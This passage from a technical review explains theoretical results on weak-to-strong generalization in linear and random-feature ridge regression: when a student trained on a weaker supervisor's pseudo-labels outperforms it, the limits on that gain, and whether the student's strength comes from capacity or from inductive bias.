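In the first row, the student removes most of the noise from the 90 unshared dimensions. In the second, the student's features all lie within the supervisor's subspace, so it can remove only the noise from the 50 dimensions it lacks. In the last row, the subspaces are identical, so the student copies the supervisor and the gain is zero. More pseudo-labels reduce the noise from unshared directions but not from shared ones. The student with d_s = 200 also gains, so a smaller subspace is not necessary.

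These variances are for the student's training inputs, because Dong and colleagues evaluate both models there. On new inputs, the student keeps a fraction d_s/(n_s − d_s − 1) of the unshared noise instead of d_s/n_s. In the first row, the fraction rises from 5% to 5.3%.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the idea with the task of identifying a car's brand. One model uses the logo and the other uses the overall design, so errors from fitting noise in the design features are almost unrelated to the logo. In the linear setting, however, the two models' feature subspaces must overlap if both can express the target exactly. The target then lies in both subspaces, so they share at least one direction, and the student inherits the supervisor's noise there.

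In tests on synthetic data with d_t = 200 and d_s = 100, averaged over 40 runs, the measured risks agree with the formula's predictions. When label noise dominates, the student improves on the supervisor at overlaps of both 10 and 90. When the noise variance is about as large as the part of the target that the features miss, the student can fail to outperform its supervisor.

The tests confirm the formula, but they are weaker evidence about useful supervisors. Their settings imply an average target variance of only about 0.0003, compared with a noise variance of 0.01. With fewer than about 6,500 true labels, the supervisor's error from noise alone exceeds the target's variance, so the supervisor does worse than always predicting zero. Dong and colleagues also had the image model CLIP learn age estimation from several older image models, and they report better weak-to-strong results when the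 features were more dissimilar.

### Errors that the student can express

The same approach works for errors that come from poor features instead of label noise. Let e = f* − f_t be the supervisor's error, and let Πf be the closest function to f that the student's features can express. With unlimited pseudo-labels and no penalty, the student learns Πf_t, and its own error splits into two orthogonal parts:

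f* − f_s = (f* − Πf*) + Πe.

The first part is what the student's features miss of the target, and the second is the supervisor's error as far as the student can express it. Comparing squared errors gives

gain = ‖e − Πe‖² − ‖f* − Πf*‖².

The student outperforms its supervisor if the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express is larger than the part of the target that the student cannot express.

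Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for finite samples and ridge penalties. They split each model's features into a principal part, whose sample statistics are close to the true ones, and a remainder that has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. They then define a matrix for each model's principal part, P_t for the supervisor and P_s for the student. Each matrix acts on a list of labels, keeping the patterns that its model can learn under its penalty and filtering out the rest.

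Their Theorem 3.8 concerns the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on true labels. For large samples, this difference approaches

‖P_s(I − P_t)y‖²/n_s,

where y is the list of true labels for the student's inputs. The factor I − P_t selects what the supervisor fails to learn, and P_s selects the part of this error that the student picks up.

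In one of their examples, the target y has variance 1. The supervisor's useful feature is √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is an irrelevant variable with variance 1, while the student's useful feature is y itself. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49z. Its excess risk is 0.40, with 0.16 from the −0.4y error and 0.24 from the 0.49z error. The student's useful feature has no component of z, so the student learns 0.6y and has an excess risk of 0.16. The student's risk is the square of the supervisor's, the same improvement that the best early-stopped student approaches in Medvedev and colleagues' linear model.

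In this example the student does not stop early, and its penalty is negligible. Both models have a very large number of weak noise features, which the student uses to fit the pseudo-labels almost perfectly, including the contribution of z. On new inputs, these features take unrelated values and have almost no effect on the prediction. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits errors in its training labels without reproducing them elsewhere. A training loss near zero therefore does not mean that the student has copied its supervisor.

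Xue and colleagues also use the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_t) can stretch a list of labels as a label-free predictor of the student's error. In three sets of experiments, they kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, using 150 small transformers for molecular prediction, 22 text-embedding models, and 28 language models that supervised the fully fine-tuned Qwen-7B. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three. This supports the theory, but better supervisor features lower both the measure and the supervisor's own error, so the correlation alone does not predict whether the student will outperform its supervisor.

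### When different features hurt

A student may have features for parts of the target that the supervisor's features miss. These features would help if the student had true labels, but pseudo-labels lack the information the student needs to use them.

Wu and colleagues state this as a geometric consistency condition. Suppose that the supervisor is the best predictor its features allow, so that its error e is the part of the target outside its feature space. The student, trained on unlimited pseudo-labels, learns the same predictor as it would from true labels if and only if

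Πe = 0.

If the condition fails, the student's excess risk is ‖Πe‖² higher than it would be with true labels, and more pseudo-labels do not reduce the difference. Wu and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives half this amount because they define risk with a factor of one half. Xue and colleagues' formula also reduces to ‖Πe‖² with unlimited data and no penalty.

The handicap is relative to training on true labels, so the student can still outperform its supervisor. In the example with y and z, the student's excess risk would be zero with true labels. With pseudo-labels it is 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the supervisor.

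The student can also do no better than its supervisor, or do worse. In the earlier example with independent inputs and the target x_1 + x_2, the supervisor used only x_1 and had an excess risk of 1. The table shows two students with other features.

| Student's features | Excess risk with pseudo-labels | Excess risk with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 and x_2 | 1 | 0 |
| x_2 only | 2 | 1 |

The first student can express the whole target but gives x_2 zero weight, because the pseudo-labels do not depend on it. The second student's only feature is unrelated to the pseudo-labels, so it predicts zero and does worse than its supervisor.

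More generally, if each model's features are selected from the same independent inputs, different features cannot produce a gain over the best supervisor. The supervisor's error then consists only of the parts of the target it misses. If the student cannot express some part of that error, it cannot express that part of the target either, so the gain is zero or negative. In Xue and colleagues' example, the student gains because the supervisor's feature mixes a relevant variable with an irrelevant one. A supervisor with limited, noisy data can also make errors that are not missing signal, which is why different features help in Dong and colleagues' setting.

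Wu and colleagues' bound for students trained by stochastic gradient descent includes a similar term, which counts only the directions the student has learned. Stopping earlier can reduce this term, but the student then misses more of the target in the directions it has not learned. Their guarantee of a weak-to-strong gain avoids the handicap by assuming both models can represent the entire target.

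Pretraining could also supply a component that the pseudo-labels lack. Moniri and Hassani study a nonlinear example in which the target has an easy and a hard component. After one gradient step on the first layer, the supervisor's weights align with the easy component but not the hard one. The student's weights start out aligned with the hard component, and one step on pseudo-labels adds the easy component without erasing the hard one. They warn, however, that too much training on the supervisor's labels can make the student lose the hard component. Their theorem covers only weight alignment and does not prove that the student has lower test error than the supervisor.

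## How large can the gain be, and would tuning the supervisor do as well?

In the random-feature examples, the best early-stopped students had an excess risk of roughly the square of the supervisor's. Medvedev and colleagues prove that no student can do much better if both models learn by rules that start from zero or shrink toward it. The limit holds for any features, even ones chosen for the task.

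Here the target has variance 1, so a model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1. The supervisor's excess risk is L.

### Predictors that shrinking cannot improve

A predictor f is shrinkage-optimal for labels g if scaling it down never improves its fit:

‖f − g‖² ≤ ‖αf − g‖² for every α between 0 and 1.

For example, if g = x_1, the predictor 0.8x_1 is shrinkage-optimal because shrinking it moves it further from g. The predictor 1.2x_1 is not, because multiplying it by 5/6 gives g exactly.

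With unlimited data, most training rules for linear models produce shrinkage-optimal predictors, meaning that scaling them down cannot improve their fit. In ridge regression, scaling a predictor down always reduces the penalty, so if it also improved the fit, the original predictor would not have minimized the objective. The same argument applies to unpenalized least squares and to any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. Gradient flow from zero also produces a shrinkage-optimal predictor at every stopping time. In each principal direction, the model has covered some fraction of the distance from zero to the label's coefficient, so scaling down moves every coefficient further from the label's.

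Theorem 4.3 of Medvedev and colleagues assumes that the supervisor is shrinkage-optimal for the target and the student is shrinkage-optimal for the pseudo-labels. The student's excess risk is then at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4,

which is never less than ¾L².

### The geometric proof

The proof treats predictors as points, with ‖f − g‖ as the distance between f and g. As α varies, ‖αf − g‖² traces a parabola. Between 0 and 1, its lowest value is at α = 1 exactly when the slope there is zero or negative, which means that ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, g⟩. Adding ‖g‖²/4 to both sides and rearranging gives

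‖f − g/2‖ ≤ ‖g‖/2.

The predictor f therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to g. For the supervisor, this diameter runs from zero to the target f*. For the student, it runs from zero to the supervisor's predictor f_t. The closest the student can come to the target is the target's distance from the centre of the student's ball, minus the radius:

‖f* − f_t/2‖ − ‖f_t‖/2.

Let A = ‖f_t‖². Expanding L = ‖f_t − f*‖² gives ⟨f_t, f*⟩ = (1 + A − L)/2, and the distance becomes

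√((1 + L)/2 − A/4) − √A/2.

This distance falls as A grows, but because the supervisor is optimally shrunk, A ≤ ⟨f_t, f*⟩, which simplifies to A ≤ 1 − L. At A = 1 − L, the distance is (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))/2, and squaring it gives the theorem.

The gain has a limit because A ≤ 1 − L. A shrinkage-optimal supervisor with a high excess risk makes small predictions, and the student's mean squared prediction cannot exceed the supervisor's.

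| Supervisor's excess risk L | Student's lowest possible excess risk | Largest share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% |

A supervisor that is only slightly better than predicting zero therefore cannot produce an accurate student. The limit is much less restrictive for accurate supervisors. Burns and colleagues took the performance gap between the supervisor and the same student trained on true labels, and measured success by the share of that gap the weakly supervised student recovers. Medvedev and colleagues note that this share can approach 100% as L goes to zero, even though the student's error is never far below L².

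A student with the right features can reach the limit exactly. Suppose the target is x_1 and z is an irrelevant variable, also with variance 1 and independent of x_1. A supervisor whose only feature is 3x_1 + z predicts 0.9x_1 + 0.3z and has an excess risk of 0.1. A student whose only feature is x_1 predicts 0.9x_1 and has an excess risk of 0.01. If its feature is x_1 + 0.028z instead, it predicts 0.908x_1 + 0.025z, and its excess risk is 0.0092, the lowest possible. Including a little z lets the student use some of the supervisor's error to make up for missing signal. Choosing this feature would require knowing both the target and the supervisor's error.

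When supervisor and student draw features from the same random distribution, the limit is slightly higher. Oliveira and Paquette show that in their formulas, the student's risk is at least L² for every target and stopping time, where L is the supervisor's risk. In a direction of variance v, the supervisor on average misses a fraction u = ν/(v + ν) of the true coefficient, where ν is its effective penalty. L is the average of u, weighted by the share of the target's variance in each direction. The student's risk is at least the average of u² with the same weights, which is at least L².

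The average of u² can be much larger than L² if the supervisor learns some parts of the target much better than others. If u is 0.01 for 90% of the target's variance and 0.5 for the rest, L is 0.059 and L² is 0.0035, but the average of u² is 0.025. The two are equal for targets with a single harmonic degree, because u is then the same for the whole target.

### Chains of students

A second student could train on the first student's predictions, a third on the second's, and so on. Theorem 4.3 does not cover such a chain, because a student that is shrinkage-optimal for its immediate predecessor need not be shrinkage-optimal for the original supervisor.

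However, no predictor in the chain can be longer than the one before it, since ‖f‖² ≤ ⟨f, g⟩ implies ‖f‖ ≤ ‖g‖. Every student's length is therefore at most √(1 − L), while the target has length 1. Corollary 4.6 of Medvedev and colleagues follows: every student in the chain has an excess risk of at least

(1 − √(1 − L))²,

which is never less than ¼L². For L = 0.1 this limit is 0.0026, and for L = 0.9 it is 0.47.

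A chain of students can beat a single student by turning the predictor toward the target in small steps. In the example with x_1 and z, the supervisor's predictor is about 18 degrees away from the target. Each student in the chain gets a single feature, slightly closer in direction to x_1 than the previous student's. With two equal turns, the final excess risk is 0.0057, and with ten it is 0.0032. The predictor loses less length overall when the turns are smaller, so the risk approaches 0.0026 as the chain grows. Choosing these features again requires knowing the target's direction. If every student uses the same features and penalty, each one only applies the same shrinkage again.

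### Training that escapes the limit

The limit does not apply to a student that starts from a pretrained predictor other than zero, or whose penalty pulls it toward one. Suppose the target is 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2, with independent inputs of variance 1. The supervisor uses only x_2, so it predicts 0.6x_2 and has an excess risk of 0.64. If Theorem 4.3 applied, the student's excess risk would be at least 0.31. But suppose pretraining gave the student the predictor 0.8x_1, which has an excess risk of 0.36. With a penalty of λ_s = 1 on the squared distance from the pretrained coefficients, instead of from zero, the student learns 0.4x_1 + 0.3x_2. Its excess risk is 0.25, lower than that of either the supervisor or the pretrained predictor.

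Medvedev and colleagues draw the same distinction for fine-tuning. The limit still applies to a student with pretrained features if it trains a new last layer from zero, but not if it continues training a pretrained last layer. If the pretrained predictor is already accurate on the task, the student can be arbitrarily better than its supervisor.

A supervisor that has fitted a noisy sample can also violate the theorem's assumptions. In the running example with 500 features and 2000 labels, the unpenalized supervisor has a squared length of 1.333 but an overlap of only 1 with the target, so it is not shrinkage-optimal. Its excess risk is 0.333. If the theorem applied, the student's excess risk could not be lower than 0.089. But the supervisor's estimate captures the full signal on average, and a student whose only feature is the target's direction inherits the noise from just one of the 500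 coefficients, so its excess risk is about 0.0007.

With the optimal penalty, the squared length equals the overlap, so the limit applies again. The same student's excess risk rises to 0.056, the square of the supervisor's 0.236, because the penalty removes some of the signal.

### Is the student only repairing a badly tuned supervisor?

In plain ridge regression, a student outperforms its supervisor only if the supervisor is under-regularized. Even the best student in the running example does slightly worse than a well-tuned supervisor (0.25 against 0.236). One could therefore object that weak-to-strong training only corrects a poorly chosen penalty.

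In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu and colleagues examine how far this objection applies when the supervisor and student have separate random features. They let the number of features, the penalties and the number of pseudo-labels scale as powers of n_t, the number of true labels, and compare the models' error exponents. A model whose risk falls as n_t^(−0.5), for example, has an exponent of 0.5.

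The best exponent is the same for both models, so no student can improve on the exponent of a supervisor that has the best penalty and enough features. For targets that are not too smooth, no method can guarantee a better exponent from n_t noisy labels. This limit applies to the student because all of its information about the target comes from those labels. The result does not rule out an improvement by a constant factor.

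Whether tuning the supervisor is worthwhile depends on which error dominates. Suppose a supervisor with many features and 1,000,000 true labels learns the D highest-variance directions. With a noise variance of 1, label noise adds an error of about D/1,000,000. Losing the signal in the remaining directions adds an error of order 1/D² in this example. The table gives orders of magnitude.

| Directions the supervisor learns | Error from noise | Lost signal | Best student's risk |
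|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | negligible | 0.0001 |

In the last two rows, noise dominates. A student that learns only the top 100 directions picks up noise only from those, so it does about as well as a well-tuned supervisor. Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable student can always improve the exponent when noise dominates. With enough features and pseudo-labels, it can reach the best exponent even when the supervisor's risk does not fall as true labels are added.

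If the number of pseudo-labels grows without limit and the penalty does not grow with it, the penalty stops mattering. Only the number of features can then restrict the student, so the student needs fewer features than its supervisor.

### Supervisors with too few features

In the table's first row, the supervisor has learned too little, and the student cannot recover the lost signal. This matches the isotropic ridge result, in which no student improves on an over-regularized supervisor. But Wu and colleagues also find cases where bias dominates and the student still improves the exponent.

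This is because their bias includes all the error that would remain if the true labels had no noise. A supervisor with few random features cannot separate the target from irrelevant directions. Like the supervisor that predicted 0.9x_1 + 0.3z, it makes errors that look like noise even when it is trained on clean labels. A student with more features can filter out some of these errors. In the isotropic setting, the two models share all their features, so an over-regularized supervisor makes no such errors for the student to remove.

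For instance, suppose the variance of the k-th direction falls as 1/k² and the target's variance in that direction as 1/k⁵. The supervisor has n_t true labels and n_t^0.3 features, or about 63 features for a million labels. According to the formulas of Wu and colleagues, the supervisor's risk falls no faster than n_t^(−0.6), whatever the penalty. The risk of a student with n_t features and n_t pseudo-labels can fall as n_t^(−0.8), the best possible rate for this target. A hundredfold increase in true labels would then reduce the supervisor's risk by a factor of about 16 and the student's by about 40.

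To match the student, the supervisor would therefore need more features as well as a better penalty. The supervisors studied by Medvedev and colleagues would also need more features, because they already make the best use of the ones they have.

To improve on such a supervisor, the student needs more features but must learn fewer directions, in this example about 16 compared with about 63 for the supervisor. Either its penalty or a limited number of pseudo-labels must impose this restriction. The target must also be concentrated enough in the high-variance directions. If both models have unlimited features, these feature errors disappear and the student can improve the exponent only by removing label noise.

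The exponents come from formulas that approximate the models' actual risks. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error, but in some settings that bound is larger than the student's risk. Their simulations, which used 20,000 input dimensions and were averaged over 25 runs, agree closely with the formulas. In the simulation where label noise dominated, the supervisor's error stayed level while a well-tuned student's fell at the best possible rate. Where labels were clean and bias dominated, two of three students improved on the supervisor's rate. When the supervisor was optimally tuned, no student improved on its rate.

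### When tuning the supervisor is not an alternative

Tuning the supervisor requires held-out true labels, but choosing the student's penalty or stopping time also requires some knowledge of the truth, so this requirement alone is a weak argument for using a student. The two choices are similarly difficult. For the unpenalized supervisor in the running example, any student penalty below 1 gives a gain if pseudo-labels are unlimited, and retraining the supervisor with any penalty below 0.875 also reduces its risk. The student has a clearer advantage if the original training data are no longer available, because retraining the supervisor would need those 2000 labels, while a student needs only unlabelled inputs and enough true labels to choose a single number.

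The supervisor may also be impossible to retrain. Zeinalpour and Najafi motivate the subject with the prospect of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. We can't retrain a person by increasing a ridge penalty, so a student that could match a well-tuned supervisor would be valuable. Whether it could depends on the person's errors. A student may be able to filter out variation in the person's judgments that has irrelevant causes, but if the person consistently ignores a relevant factor, the labels contain no information about it. The linear results do not show which kind of error is more common in people.

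Third, a student with informative features can outperform an optimally tuned supervisor, so it can help even when retraining is possible. In the weighted ridge example, the student favours a direction with an alignment of 0.8, and its excess risk was 0.202, compared with 0.236 for the supervisor.

Tuning the supervisor for its own accuracy can make this student worse. Theorem 8 of Moniri and Hassani implies that the same kind of student can reach an excess risk of 0.173 when trained on unlimited pseudo-labels from the unpenalized supervisor. That supervisor is less accurate than the tuned one, but it preserves the signal along the favoured direction, and the student can remove most of the extra noise in other directions.

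If the true labels are still available, it is better to use the favoured direction when training on them. A weighted ridge model that does this has an excess risk of 0.161 with the best penalty. For this task, weak-to-strong training is useful mainly when the true labels and the student's knowledge of the favoured direction cannot be combined in one model.

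## Does a student's strength lie in its capacity or in its inductive bias?

Papers on weak-to-strong training usually call the student the strong model, but they differ on what makes it strong. One answer is capacity, the range of functions a model can express. In a random-feature model, capacity grows with the number of features, or width. The other answer is inductive bias, which determines which of those functions training selects. The two are hard to separate in pretrained networks, because a larger network usually also has different features. In linear models, researchers can change one while holding the other nearly fixed.

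A student can outperform its supervisor even when both are ridge regressions with the same features and the same penalty, so its strength can't come from capacity alone. Capacity still matters, because a student that cannot express the target loses signal that the supervisor had learned.

### What width does in a random-feature student

Medvedev and colleagues make the clearest case for capacity. Their supervisor and student use random features drawn from the same distribution, and neither has any pretraining. Medvedev and colleagues therefore attribute the student's gain to "the size advantage of the student". They contrast this student with one whose inductive bias is better suited to the task, such as a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce colleagues' names from someone who speaks no Chinese.

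The earlier example with one relevant input and a million irrelevant ones shows how a student's size affects its error. The irrelevant part of each random feature has a variance of 100. A student that combines M_s features partly averages these parts out, leaving an error of about 100/M_s even if its labels are perfect. A student with 10,000 features, as many as the supervisor, therefore removes the supervisor's random errors but adds equally large errors of its own. The table gives the excess risk of students with unlimited pseudo-labels, compared with 0.0098 for the supervisor.

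| Student's features | Stopped at τ = 9 | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 100,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0098 |
| Unlimited | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |

If training stops early, a wider student is always better here. If training runs to convergence, extra width helps up to a point and then removes the gain, because a wide enough student can reproduce the supervisor's errors. The student with 100,000 features keeps most of its gain because it can express only about a tenth of those errors.

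Width also changes which directions early stopping suppresses. In a narrow student, the principal directions of the feature space mix the relevant input with irrelevant ones, so no stopping time can separate them. In a wide student, these directions are close to the inputs themselves, so early stopping works as described earlier. Medvedev and colleagues explain their result similarly. The extra features help because they make the student learn in a more useful order, but early stopping has to keep the student from using the additional functions it can express.

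A much smaller model can have the same advantage. A student whose only feature is x_1 also reaches an excess risk of 0.0001, without early stopping. However, whoever builds this student has to know that x_1 is the relevant input. Width can substitute for that knowledge when the relevant input has a high variance.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Medvedev and colleagues distinguish a generic inductive bias, which favours certain directions, from a specialized one, which favours a particular predictor. Their wide student has a generic bias toward high-variance directions. By crediting its size, they mean that it needs no specialized bias or pretraining, and the calculation supports that claim.

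### Changing width and pseudo-labels separately

Zeinalpour and Najafi use the same kind of linear random features in their second model, Case II, but train the student to convergence without a penalty. Of the d inputs, k are relevant and have variance 1. The rest are irrelevant, and their total variance stays fixed as d grows. The supervisor has M_t features and unlimited, noiseless true labels. The student has M_s features of its own and n_s pseudo-labels. All these counts grow in proportion to d.

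With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student learns the closest function to the supervisor's predictor that its features can express. If both models have more than k features, this gives a simple approximation for large d:

R_s ≈ R_own + q·R_t, with q = (M_s − k)/(d − k).

Here R_s and R_t are the excess risks of the student and the supervisor, and R_own is the excess risk the student would have with true labels. q is the average share of the supervisor's error that the student's features can express. A wider student has a lower R_own, which is the benefit of capacity, but its higher q means it copies more of the supervisor's error.

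For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs are relevant and the supervisor has 1,000 features. The table shows both parts of the student's risk as percentages of the supervisor's.

| Student's features | R_own | Copied error | Student's excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 105% |
| 2,700 | 18% | 23% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 47% | 54% |
| 9,000 | 1% | 89% | 90% |
| 10,000 or more | 0% | 100% | 100% |

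The best student has about 2,700 features, well above the supervisor's 1,000 but far below the number needed to express every linear function of the inputs.

Theorem 5.4 of Zeinalpour and Najafi covers limited pseudo-labels. The conditions for a gain use the quantity

Λ = (d − k)(M_t − k)/(d − M_t),

which is about 528 in the example. (If the supervisor has fewer than k features, Λ is k − M_t.) If the student has fewer features than pseudo-labels and fewer than d, it gains when M_s exceeds k + Λ and

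n_s > 2M_s(M_s − k)/(M_s − k − Λ).

In the example, a student needs more than about 1,028 features to outperform its supervisor. With 2,700 features, it also needs more than about 7,100 pseudo-labels, and any number above that works. The student's limited width already filters the supervisor's errors, so extra pseudo-labels only reduce the student's own sampling error.

If the student has fewer pseudo-labels than features and fewer than d, the filtering has to come from the pseudo-labels, as in Case I. The student then outperforms its supervisor only if the number of pseudo-labels falls within a bounded range. For a student with 20,000 features, that range is roughly 1,060 to 9,400. With more than 10,000 pseudo-labels, the student copies the supervisor exactly.

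For a fixed number of pseudo-labels, increasing the student's width can also help, then hurt, then help again. With 8,000 pseudo-labels, the theorem predicts a gain for students with about 1,300 to 3,200 features and for students with more than about 17,200. A student with 8,500 features has more capacity than one with 2,700, yet it does worse than the supervisor. Unpenalized least squares becomes unstable when the numbers of features and examples are close, and this adds more error than the student filters out.

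Zeinalpour and Najafi tested the theorem in simulations with 400 inputs. In one, 80 inputs were relevant, the supervisor had 64 features and the student had 320. The theorem predicted that the student would outperform its supervisor only if it had more than about 686 pseudo-labels, with no upper limit. The simulated student began to do so at about 761. When they instead fixed the number of pseudo-labels at 900 and varied the student's number of features, the predicted minimum was about 101 features and the simulated one about 118. As a control, they gave the student fewer pseudo-labels or fewer features than relevant inputs, and it never outperformed its supervisor.

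All of these supervisors had fewer features than there were relevant inputs, which limits what the simulations show about the size of the gain. As d grows, the excess risk of such a supervisor approaches 1 − M_t/k, which is 0.2 for the one with 64 features. This remaining error comes from missing signal, which no student can restore. The error a student can remove comes from the irrelevant inputs and shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The theorem correctly gives the sign of the gain, but for large d the gain is a negligible share of the supervisor's risk. When the supervisor has more than k features, as in the example with 10,000 inputs, the student can remove a substantial share.

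### When the student can be narrower

A student can outperform its supervisor without a capacity advantage, even when the two have different representations. In an earlier example, a student with the single feature x_1 outperformed a supervisor with the single feature 3x_1 + z. Zeinalpour and Najafi say their theorem confirms that a capacity advantage is necessary once the representations differ. This is true in Case II, where both models draw features from the same distribution and the supervisor has no sampling error.

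If the supervisor has fitted label noise, a narrower student can do better even when both models draw features from the same distribution. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu and colleagues show that the number of directions a model learns is roughly the smallest of three counts: its features, its training examples, and the directions its penalty leaves mostly intact. Their Corollary 1 shows that the student's risk can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's only if the supervisor learns more directions than the student, which they call being "richer".

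The earlier example with 1,000,000 noisy labels meets this condition when the supervisor learns 1,000 or more directions, because the best student learns only about 100. If the variance of the k-th direction falls as 1/k², a student can learn about 100 directions either with just 100 features, unlimited pseudo-labels and a negligible penalty, or with a million features, a million pseudo-labels and the right penalty.

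In this example, the student's width matters only because it sets the number of directions the student learns, and a penalty can set that number instead. The student needs to be wide when the supervisor's errors come from having too few features, as with the earlier supervisor that had about 63 features.

The nonlinear student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* is harder to classify. Its supervisor is a linear convolutional network, so adding an activation function changes both what the student can express and what it learns most easily. A gain does not show which change was responsible.

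### Strength as a match between features and task

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues conclude that high capacity alone does not make a student strong. Its features must also compress the task's signal into a small number of high-variance directions, a number they call the task-specific intrinsic dimension, k†. This number depends on both the model and the task, so a model can be strong for one task and weak for another.

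Their bound on the student's risk, with the best stopping time, is proportional to

(k†)^(2α_s/(2α_s+1)) · N^(1/[α_t(2α_s+1)] − 1),

up to logarithmic factors. N is the number of true labels, and α_t and α_s describe how quickly the variances of the supervisor's and student's features fall with rank. With α_s = 2, reducing k† from 100 to 10 lowers the bound by a factor of about 6.

Wu and colleagues measure capacity by α, with a smaller α meaning a larger space of functions. They also list a slowly falling spectrum and a high feature rank as signs of a strong model, but they derive those two criteria from results on ordinary distillation, in which a strong supervisor trains a weaker student. The weak-to-strong bound favors the student with less capacity when N is large. With α_t = 2, the bound on the student's risk falls as N^(−0.84) for α_s = 1.1 and as N^(−0.94) for α_s = 4. The student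 with α_s = 4 has a steeper spectrum, which separates the signal from the supervisor's noise more sharply.

This comparison favours inductive bias partly because of its assumptions. The bound applies only when both models can express the target and the target's signal lies in the top k† directions, so extra capacity cannot help. If the target had signal in low-variance directions, a student with a steep spectrum would learn it very slowly.

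Dong and colleagues measure capacity by approximation error, which is how far a model's best fit with its features is from the target, and by the number of dimensions the model needs for that fit. A stronger model has a lower approximation error and usually needs fewer dimensions. They cite a 2021 study by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found that better pretraining tends to reduce the number of dimensions fine-tuning needs. A strong student is therefore often the smaller model when size is measured in dimensions needed, which is the measure that matters for linear regression.

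Dong and colleagues also point out that the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments outperformed their supervisors on easy tasks, where the supervisors had enough capacity to do well. A theory in which the supervisor fails only because it cannot express the target does not explain those gains. When pseudo-labels are unlimited, the student's dimension drops out of Dong and colleagues' formula, and only the student's overlap with the supervisor matters.

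### Evidence from trained networks

Experiments with pretrained networks are closer to practice, but most of them change the student's capacity and features together.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu and colleagues first ran a synthetic regression with 100 inputs. They trained the supervisor on 2,000 noisy labels and the student on a practically unlimited supply of pseudo-labels. The student did best partway through training, and early stopping mattered most when the target depended on few inputs. Only training time varied along each curve, so the effect comes from regularization. But the signal was weak, with a target variance of 0.01 to about 0.045 compared with a noise variance of 1, so the simulation provides little evidence about accurate supervisors.

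A test on real images used UTKFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age. The supervisor was a linear model on frozen features from ResNet-18, an image classifier, fitted to 1,000 labelled faces. The student was a linear model on frozen features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and was trained for five passes over the data. The student's weights became concentrated in a few of the 768 principal directions of its features. This is consistent with a low intrinsic dimension, but short gradient training favours high-variance directions for any target, so some concentration would appear even if the intrinsic dimension were high.

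The supervisor in this test had a ridge penalty of only 10^(−6) and about half as many features as labels, so it was probably under-regularized. If the student outperformed it, the reason could be CLIP's better features or the student's short training. Comparing the student with a well-tuned supervisor would help separate these explanations.

Wu and colleagues compared five pretrained image models as students on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset. They trained only a linear classifier on each model's features, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For each model, they found the smallest number of principal directions that retained 90% of its full accuracy. The more accurate models needed fewer directions. They also used AlexNet, a much older image classifier, as the supervisor and tracked the share of the performance gap, measured in test loss, that each student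 recovered. Weak-to-strong training increased this share.

These results fit the view that strong models concentrate the signal, but they do not rule out other explanations. The five models differ in architecture, pretraining and the width of their final layers, which ranges from 384 to about 3,000 features. A layer's intrinsic dimension cannot exceed its number of features, so a low value could partly reflect a narrow layer. In a separate measurement on UTKFace, Wu and colleagues found that more expressive models had spectra that fell more slowly. Real models can thus be strong by both definitions, so it is difficult to tell which property produces the gain.

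Besides their own age-estimation tests, Dong and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who compared different pairs of models and found a strong negative correlation between the similarity of the two models and their weak-to-strong performance. This supports the idea that a student benefits from making different errors than its supervisor. It does not isolate the effect of regularization, because less similar models can also differ in their features, size and training data.

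Zeinalpour and Najafi report that in the language-model experiments of *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025), the student's gain eventually fell toward zero as the number of pseudo-labels increased, even when the student had much more capacity than its supervisor. They see this as matching the upper limit on pseudo-labels in their own theory. The match is only qualitative, because more pseudo-labels can also mean more training steps, and longer training alone can make a student copy its supervisor.

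Early stopping in weak-to-strong training goes back to the 2023 language-model experiments of Burns and colleagues, and Medvedev and colleagues offer their theory to explain its observed role. Penalties have received less attention. Wu and colleagues ran random-feature ridge experiments, including a test on images of handwritten digits, in which the supervisor and student had the same width and sample size and the student's penalty was always twice the supervisor's. The student's measured error closely followed the formulas as the penalties changed. These experiments keep capacity equal but use random features instead of pretrained ones.

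A more direct test in a language model would use the same pretrained model as supervisor and student and change only the student's training time or its weight decay, the counterpart of a ridge penalty. Any gain would then come from regularization or from the fresh inputs, and a second student with the supervisor's exact settings would show how much the fresh inputs contribute. None of the comparisons between pretrained networks described here uses this design.
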